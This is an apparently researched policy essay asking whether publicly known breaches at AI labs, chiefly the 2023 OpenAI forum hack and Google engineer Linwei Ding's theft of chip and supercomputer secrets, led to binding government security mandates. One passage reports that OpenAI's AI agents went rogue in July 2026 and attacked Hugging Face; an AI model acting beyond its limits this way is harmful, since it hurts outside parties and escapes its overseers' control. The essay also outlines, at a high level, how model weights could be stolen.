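# Whether disclosed AI lab security breaches triggered government security mandates, 2023–2026

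## The expectation that a theft brings mandates, and how to test it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, several security failures at these companies have become public. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, a Google engineer copied files on the company's AI work, outsiders reached an Anthropic model meant only for selected users, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents attacked another company. Forecasters of fast AI progress usually imagine a worse breach, in which a foreign state steals a leading model and the shocked US government then imposes security requirements on labs that had been setting their own. By December 2026 there had been enough incidents to start testing whether governments react to breaches this way.

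### Model weights and the attackers who want them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on a vast quantity of data until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the file can then run the model. Theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training costs, the data collection and most of the research. They still need computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the numbers fill), but they may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

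A lab also cannot supervise a stolen copy. A lab can watch for abuse and cut off a customer because the model runs on machines the lab controls. A thief runs the copy elsewhere and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Defenders have one advantage in the size of a frontier model's weights. The weights take up terabytes, so a large transfer might set off an alarm, and few employees ever need to read the whole file. Research know-how is much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and design knowledge scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. A lab may never learn that this knowledge has leaked.

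RAND's 2024 study proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for comparing how well labs protect their weights. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a lab should be able to keep out. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the lab can likely stop | Some measures that first appear at this level |
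|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, logs of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
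| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the attacking state places on stealing the model weights. A top cyber power can mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but it reserves the kind SL5 is meant to stop for a handful of targets. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

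These levels are approximate. RAND offered them as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard, and warned that judging whether a real system meets one is difficult and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

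### What the scenarios predict

The best-known version of the expectation is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (April 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional lab named OpenBrain. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached security level 3 (SL3). Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal the weights and has to decide whether to wait for a better model. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, a model almost as good as the best human experts at engineering AI research. A cabinet member raises nationalisation, but the President declines and instead adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. Attackers then steal the model in under two hours, using an insider's administrator credentials to copy about 4% of it from each of about 25 servers.

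The White House responds by putting military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft, and by trying to sabotage the Chinese lab. By May the defence contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. By August the White House is ordering the company to restrict its internet connections further and is wiretapping its employees. Some of the measures also apply to rival labs. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario with the same fictional lab, the White House responds to the theft by putting its own people on the security teams of all three leading companies and writing new security terms into their contracts.

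Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had sent the company's board a memo about its security, made the other famous prediction in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he worries most that China will steal the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just as such systems are about to speed up progress enormously. The United States would then lose its lead, and with it any time to make the technology safe. He doubts that private companies can prevent this alone, and predicts that Washington "will realize the situation is unbearable and demand a security crackdown".

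Neither work quite says that theft causes mandates. In *AI 2027*, the government sets the first new security terms before the theft, after officials have seen what Agent-2 can do. The theft then makes the government act faster and more broadly. Aschenbrenner ties the crackdown to the approach of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and would expect it even without a theft. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he writes that the discovery of Chinese infiltration of the labs will "perhaps" cause "a big stir", but he attributes Washington's change of mood around 2026 or 2027 to people beginning to feel how powerful the technology is.

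The expectation can take a strong or a weaker form. The strong claim is that a breach produces binding security rules that would not otherwise exist. The weaker claim is that growing AI capability and rivalry with China lead the government to get involved anyway, and a breach only speeds this up. A series of breaches with no rules after them would count against the strong claim but leave the weaker one largely intact. Security rules that appear without any breach would fit the weaker claim fairly well.

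### Kinds of breach

"Disclosed breach" here means a publicly known failure of a lab's security or control, which covers four kinds of event. Outsiders may steal information, as a hacker did in 2023 by getting into OpenAI's messaging system and obtaining private details of its technology. An insider may steal it, as the Google engineer Linwei Ding did. People may use a model without authorisation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, recounts how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited launch, through access the company had given a contractor. Finally, a model may itself act outside its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026)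 counts this incident among the year's breaches.

Some episodes are borderline cases. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website system, then mistakenly published source code for its Claude Code application. Neither exposure required a break-in. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, did break into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). But they were working within a bug-hunting programme, as Rao notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Their work revealed a weakness without the harm of a hostile attack, so a government would have less reason to treat it as an emergency.

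Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to classify because it copies some of the model's abilities without taking its weights. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Mahmood (2026) reports that all the major US AI companies have accused Chinese firms of distillation, which the companies describe as a violation of their terms of service. Securing the weights would not stop it, because it can be done through the same interface that paying customers use. RAND still includes distillation in its list of 38 attack methods.

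The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Vetting employees does not prevent a contractor's careless login. A fully isolated network protects the weights, but people can still leave with the know-how they remember. A government's reaction to a rogue agent is some evidence of how governments treat alarming AI incidents in general, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after a foreign theft.

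### Kinds of government response

Government responses need to be defined with the same care, since they can take many forms. The scenarios predict security mandates, meaning binding requirements that a lab protect its models, weights or secrets to some standard. The European Union's AI Act contains one, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. A reporting duty requires less of a lab, which could file every report on time and still have poor security. California, for example, requires frontier developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents".

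An access restriction is a binding order about who may use or receive a model. The leading example is the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Even a severe order of this kind may not make a lab's models any harder to steal. The weakest measures are voluntary commitments, which are promises to a government that no law enforces. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights.

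The contract terms in *AI 2027* fall between these. A company that signs a defence contract has to honour it and may lose the business if it does not. But the company can decline to sign, whereas a statute applies without its consent. Such terms are best treated as real pressure short of a mandate. The later White House order to restrict OpenBrain's internet connections would count as a full mandate.

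### Four questions for every case

With the terms fixed, the same four questions apply to each breach:

1. Did a binding measure follow?
2. Did the people who made the measure name the breach as their reason?
3. Was the measure already under way before the breach?
4. Does the measure require labs to be more secure?

A duty is "binding" if a law, regulation or lawful order imposes it and breaking it has consequences. Hearings, critical letters and new pledges do not qualify. Prosecuting a thief does not qualify either, because it does not change what the lab has to do.

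The second and third questions are about cause and have to be considered together. A rule that arrives after a breach may have nothing to do with it. One obvious check is whether the rule's makers cited the breach in the text of the order, the findings of the bill or the sponsor's speeches. But politicians have good reason to use a recent scandal to promote an old proposal, so a mention proves little if the same clause was in a draft six months earlier. The breach may still have won votes or made the wording stricter, but that would need its own evidence. The lack of a mention is also inconclusive, since officials who act on classified intelligence may be unable to give their real reason.

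Without the fourth question, it would be easy to mistake any forceful intervention for evidence that the scenarios were right. Reporting duties and access restrictions, for example, can pass the first three questions but fail the fourth.

The theft in *AI 2027* can serve as a test case for these questions. A binding measure follows, at the latest with the White House order of August 2027, and it requires more security. The link to the breach is fairly clear, because preventing another theft is the declared priority of the government staff who join OpenBrain. But the President had begun tightening security before the weights were stolen, which complicates the answer to the third question. A clean case for the strong claim requires a yes to the first, second and fourth questions and a no to the third, so the scenario most associated with the idea does not fully meet that standard.

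This method can't show what would have happened in 2026 without a given breach. It also covers only breaches that became public, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never did. A government might learn of a theft and pressure a lab privately, without leaving evidence that outsiders could find.

### No confirmed theft, and labs that a state could rob

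The theft of model weights at the centre of the scenarios has not happened, as far as the public knows. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, reported that no confirmed and publicly documented case was known as of December 2025. No lab or government appears to have confirmed one since, and press coverage in early December 2026 still described such a theft as a possibility.

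Model weights have leaked without a break-in at a lab. RAND pointed to one leading model that had leaked permanently, a Meta model in 2023, and possibly a second, from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaked through people to whom the companies had given access.

No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, but one could have happened, since skilled state intruders often go unnoticed for years. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research and code. He offered no evidence, but nothing on the public record rules it out. The strong claim, that the theft of a frontier model would bring mandates, has not been tested, because every case so far concerns a lesser breach. Even if lesser breaches produced no mandates, the theft of a frontier model still might.

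The labs' defences would probably not prevent such a theft. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not independently verify the story. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the story in detail, and *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises it as placing both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two labs' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully" at SL3. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put frontier labs at roughly SL3, which is also about where *AI 2027* placed OpenBrain in mid-2026, some months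 before its fictional theft.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as the software through which staff reach the weights, are hard to judge from outside, and RAND itself had warned how contestable these ratings are. But Anthropic had already conceded the larger point. In its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, the company said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It called two threats "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily to get there. The remark about insiders gives RAND's assessments some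 support, since SL3 includes protection against insiders, though RAND's examples at that level are more often disgruntled employees than agents trained by a foreign service.

The remaining dispute is whether the two labs are at SL3 or slightly below it. Either way, they fall short of SL4, the first level meant to withstand routine operations by a major intelligence agency.

The labs have been responding voluntarily. In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they were recruiting from the US intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The companies sought these recruits themselves, whereas in *AI 2027* the White House supplies such people after the theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* saw "no current indication that the government will compel action". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security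 adviser, argued in the Financial Times story that the labs could do much more to protect their models and that the government should require it.

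## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board of directors. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times made the breach public on July 4, 2024, citing two anonymous sources who knew about it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

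### What the hacker took, and why OpenAI kept quiet

The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' messages to one another, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. OpenAI says the hacker did not get source code or customer data either, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024). None of the press accounts describes the posts, so outsiders can't tell whether the stolen details would have been valuable to a competitor.

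The Times reported that OpenAI's executives did not announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they did not consider it a threat to national security. They believed the hacker was a private individual acting alone, with "no known ties" to a foreign government. After the story broke, OpenAI added that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

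The national security reason is the weaker of the two. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI knew of none, and the company did not call the FBI, the agency best placed to check. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, but nobody outside the company seems to have tested its judgement at the time. Some employees still worried that China could also steal the company's technology, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security.

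About a month after the all-hands meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the company maintained "strict internal security controls", hired outsiders to test its defences and had built controls against the theft of models and data. He did not mention the breach. His claim may still have been true, since strict controls sometimes fail and the hacker did not reach the models. But the senators had no way of knowing that an intruder had recently got past some of those controls. OpenAI also had chances to tell others in government. Altman wrote in the same testimony that the company had discussed AI with the President, the Vice President and senior White House officials earlier that month.

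### The memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later predicted a government security crackdown in *Situational Awareness*, was then a technical program manager at OpenAI working on the safety of future AI systems. According to the Times, he sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* and reported that the company had fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, on the same grounds. They could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked.

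Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that OpenAI's human resources department formally warned him for taking the memo to the board, and that the company later told him this was a reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said that human resources told him worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner described the leaked material as a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster.

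OpenAI disputes that the memo led to his dismissal. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, including this incident, which she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. The two sides may be referring to different leaks. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports, citing the outlet that broke the story, that the alleged leak was to journalists.

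The published accounts don't settle whether the breach happened before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, as the company claims. Fortune (2025) puts his time there at about a year, ending two months before he published his essays, so he probably arrived in the spring of 2023, close to the all-hands meeting. That fits OpenAI's claim. But in Zvi's summary, the memo already existed when "a major security incident" led him to share it with the board. If that incident was the forum breach, as the Times took it to be, he was already at the company and OpenAI's statement is wrong. If OpenAI is right, he was probably reacting to a later incident that the company has not described publicly.

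The dispute over the dismissal matters little to whether the breach led to a government mandate. In both accounts, the memo went to the board, which could have ordered better security at OpenAI but not at other labs. Neither side says that anyone passed the memo to the government.

### What Congress did with the news

At least one advocacy group in Washington responded by calling for security mandates, as the scenarios would lead one to expect. Eight days after the story broke, the Center for AI Policy, in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), urged Congress to require breach notification and regular independent audits by law, and to penalise negligent security. It reasoned that if a lone hacker could get in, better-funded attackers working for China or North Korea probably could too.

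On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators (Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King) wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety, security and employment practices at OpenAI. They cited the Times story among five press reports that had prompted the letter, and again at the fifth question, where they asked how OpenAI would stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

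The senators cited the breach as one of their reasons for acting, but they only requested information. They set a deadline of August 13 and threatened no consequence for missing it. In their last question, they asked for documents on how OpenAI planned to meet the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House the year before, which suggests they had little else to hold the company to.

OpenAI replied on July 31. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, assured the senators of the company's dedication to "rigorous safety protocols". A follow-up letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan describes more of the reply (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The OpenAI measures it lists would do little to keep a hacker out: an anonymous hotline for staff concerns, a decision to drop non-disparagement agreements, an internal board that approves the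 release of the most capable models, and a coming agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to the company's next model.

Lawmakers soon stopped mentioning the breach in their correspondence. Warren and Trahan wrote about whistleblowers and Altman's personal investments, and did not cite it. Neither did Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), whose letter of August 1 was about agreements that might stop employees from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI was also facing scandals that summer over restrictions on employees' speech, departing safety researchers and a rushed product launch, which competed with the previous year's hack for attention.

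### The September 2024 hearing

More alarming public evidence about OpenAI's security came ten weeks after the breach was disclosed and did not involve the hacker. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI, told the Senate judiciary subcommittee on September 17 that there had been "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). His claim concerns the model weights themselves, and the period he described must overlap with the breach or come close to it.

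In answer to a question, Saunders said the weakness arose because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and so was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Later in the hearing he warned that a foreign government might steal an advanced system before anyone understood how dangerous it was, leaving two countries in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use it.

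No senator or witness mentioned the breach in the full record of the hearing (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), though the occasion was close to ideal for raising it. Helen Toner, one of the witnesses, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023 and so was a director when the executives reported the breach. Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurances about safety testing and asked Toner whether they were accurate. He did not ask about Altman's assurances on security, which the Times story had by then made look incomplete.

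The senators running the hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, already had a draft framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal said it would license companies doing high-risk AI development, create an oversight body, and set rules on labelling AI content and on liability for harm. Saunders supported the oversight body and asked for independent testing of models and legal protection for whistleblowers. He did not ask Congress for a minimum standard for protecting weights, even though he had just described how easily someone could have taken them.

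The breach and its disclosure led to no binding security requirement. In April 2026, almost two years after the disclosure, Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) still described the United States as lacking a federal regulatory framework for AI. This time she cited the breach, as a case of thieves having already taken trade secrets from a leading company, but her security proposals were mild. She wanted the government to share more intelligence with the labs, clarify that antitrust law lets them cooperate on defence, consider removing legal obstacles to vetting staff, and "push" the companies to do better. The compulsory measures she suggested were about information, such as using the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry, to make companies share it through secure channels.

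None of these letters or testimonies cites a bill or agency rule that mentions the forum breach in its findings, though one may exist. Even then, the breach could have triggered the measure only if work on the measure was not already under way. In the story that revealed the breach, the Times reported that federal officials and state lawmakers were already pushing for rules on releasing dangerous AI systems.

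### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own reforms are harder to link to the breach by timing, because the company had known about it since 2023. It fixed the flaw. In April 2023, the same month executives told staff about the breach, it also launched a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security holes. The timing suggests that the breach may have prompted the programme, but Altman presented it in his testimony as an ordinary improvement.

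OpenAI made larger changes a year later. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman and three other directors, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, as FOX Business reported in *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee. Both changes came before the Times story, so public embarrassment over the hack cannot explain them. The breach and Aschenbrenner's memo may have influenced them privately, but OpenAI's statements connect the breach only with the repair and with continued investment in security.

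Saunders told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. But he had left before the committee existed, so his testimony is much better evidence about the company's security in 2023 than about the reforms' effects.

### How secrecy removes the trigger

A breach can lead to a mandate only if someone detects it and tells the government, and the government then acts. The scenarios say little about how the government finds out. In *AI 2027*, the lab already works closely with the Department of Defense when China steals its model, so the White House can respond immediately. In 2023, OpenAI detected the intrusion but decided, by its own criteria, that the government did not need to know.

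About 15 months passed between the all-hands meeting and the Times story. In that time, Altman testified to the Senate, OpenAI and six other companies negotiated security promises with the White House, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. Officials could not have been reacting to the forum breach in any of this unless someone had told them about it privately. According to the Times, OpenAI did not tell law enforcement, and there is no sign that it told anyone else in government.

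No law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach. American breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, and OpenAI said the hacker took no customer information. In June 2024, a month before the breach became public, Saunders and other current and former employees of frontier labs wrote in an open letter that AI companies had "only weak obligations" to share information about their risks and protective measures with governments, and none to share it with the public. Saunders later attached the letter to his testimony.

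Without a reporting duty, a lab can keep a breach secret, and legislators feel little pressure to create such a duty while breaches stay hidden. This breach became public because two people told a newspaper about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their equity in the company. Grassley, Warren and Trahan never mentioned the breach, but their letters about whistleblowers had some bearing on security because they were meant to protect the kind of person who had revealed it.

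The delay in disclosure may also have made a mandate less likely. By July 2024, OpenAI had long since fixed the vulnerability, and the stolen discussions were more than a year old in a field that moves quickly, so legislators who read the story had no emergency to respond to. But the government still imposed no mandate after the breach became public on July 4. Secrecy cannot explain that inaction, and the obvious candidate is that the breach was not very serious.

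### Whether the breach was too small to count

Several commentators at the time considered the breach minor. According to The Blaze, TechCrunch thought that what the hacker took was minor compared with what they could have reached, such as models in progress and secret plans. SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant", assuming that OpenAI had given its employees a full account. If they were right, we can learn little from the breach about how the US government would respond to the theft of a frontier model.

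Toner's testimony gives a reason to doubt that the stolen information was trivial. She writes that a lab's design know-how often takes the form of a few sentences, or even one, and an employee forum about the latest technology is a likely place to find it. If so, a hacker could take something valuable without accessing the weights. But Toner also writes that the field broadly treats the weights as the most important thing to protect, and nobody has shown that the forum posts included a secret of the kind she describes.

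The Center for AI Policy's argument that a lone hacker's success shows what a state could do also has a gap. Companies usually guard a chat forum less closely than the servers that hold their most valuable property, so breaching the forum does not prove that the hacker could have breached those servers. Saunders's testimony partly fills this gap. If hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4, an outsider who had hijacked one engineer's account might have been able to take it too. Senators had both pieces of evidence by September 2024 but do not seem to have connected them.

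A stronger version of the objection is that AI did not matter enough in 2024 for a theft to prompt a strong government response. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else had it. The Times also reported little evidence that current systems were a significant risk to national security. A government that heard this from the industry had no strong reason to treat even stolen weights as a crisis, let alone stolen forum posts. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials have already seen how capable the stolen model is.

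The forum breach therefore counts for little as a test of the strong claim, and someone who believes the scenarios would have predicted roughly this outcome, with no mandate afterwards. It is better evidence for two narrower points. First, a lab that found an intruder kept it from the government for over a year, apparently without breaking any law. Second, when the breach became public and sworn testimony followed within weeks that employees could have stolen the company's best model, Congress did not treat the two together as a warning that called for binding security rules before a worse theft.

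## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Google reacted to its breach very differently from OpenAI. In January 2024, about a week after hearing that its engineer Linwei Ding had presented a start-up in Beijing, the company went to the FBI. Agents searched Ding's house the next day, and prosecutors charged him two months later. The government therefore knew about the breach almost as soon as Google understood it, but it acted against Ding, and later against the Chinese firms that had backed him, without requiring Google to improve its security.

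### What Ding took

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's trade secrets to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's Tensor Processing Units (AI chips it designs for itself), its systems of graphics processing units (the more common AI chips), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

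Some accounts give much larger figures because they include pages that prosecutors did not allege contained trade secrets. The Wire China, drawing on the trial, reports that Ding copied more than 14,000 pages, of which the government alleged 2,425 contained trade secrets.

Ding took no model weights, so the documents he took would not have let anyone run Gemini, Google's leading model. Anyone using them would still have had to obtain chips, build a data centre and train their own model. But infrastructure secrets could be especially useful in China, where US restrictions limit access to advanced chips and companies are looking for domestic alternatives, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) notes.

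The two sides at the trial disagreed about how useful the files were. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents the government called trade secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone, and the judge found that he had never used them to build a product, according to a defence filing described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

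### How Google missed the copying

Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He uploaded the first 129 files on May 21, 2022. That month he had his first call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the copying removed details such as a document's authors and original folder, which the company's monitoring software used to flag suspicious activity. Google's tracking software also records about six million uploads and downloads a day, which made the copying harder to detect.

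Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for linking thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. In November, while still a Google employee, he pitched the company in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. In one slide, he promised to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. When he returned to China in December, he had an intern swipe his badge at the office in California so that he would seem to be there. Google failed to notice that his laptop's internet address was in China.

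That month, Google's security staff saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some containing information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. By then, Ding had uploaded all 14,000 pages. He also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in the two weeks before he resigned on December 26.

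Google discovered the full extent of the copying only after someone outside the company told it about the Beijing presentation. It suspended Ding's access within an hour and then reviewed his logs. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI searched his house the day before. Google's own monitoring had flagged a small fraction of the files, and its first inquiry had ended with a promise from Ding, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit when it says the company detected the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats was "horrific".

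Ding's case shows that an insider removed valuable AI secrets for a year without using especially sophisticated methods, but it doesn't show that he could have taken a model. His lawyers said at the trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and Google presumably gives far fewer people access to its model weights.

### What prosecutors had to prove

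A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, a superseding indictment charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

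Both offences require a trade secret, which means information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. They differ mainly in what the thief must have intended.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit that prosecutors must prove | The thief intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | The thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls |
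| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Ding's seven counts | Convictions stand | Judge overturned the convictions |

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the espionage charge did not require prosecutors to show that China's government had sponsored the theft or received any secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). They did have to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, not just China in general or himself. That benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

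After the trial, on August 20, 2026, Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and left the theft convictions in place. He found the evidence for espionage insufficient because Ding had finished his uploads by the spring of 2023, and the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from that autumn, when he courted state-owned companies as customers and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

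Prosecutors argued that Ding's download in December 2023 continued the same crime, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Chhabria answered that Ding had completed the theft by April, and that prosecutors had not told the jury the download was a theft. Chhabria wrote in his order that the trial evidence suggested only that Ding had later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

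Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The espionage counts might not have added much to the sentence, despite their high maximum penalty. The Justice Department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy* reports an 18-month sentence for Hao Zhang, another defendant in northern California, whose convictions included economic espionage.

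The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### How close the case comes to the scenarios

If Chhabria is right, Ding stole for personal commercial gain, and Chinese intelligence had no known part in the theft. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A theft of that kind differs greatly from the operation in *AI 2027*.

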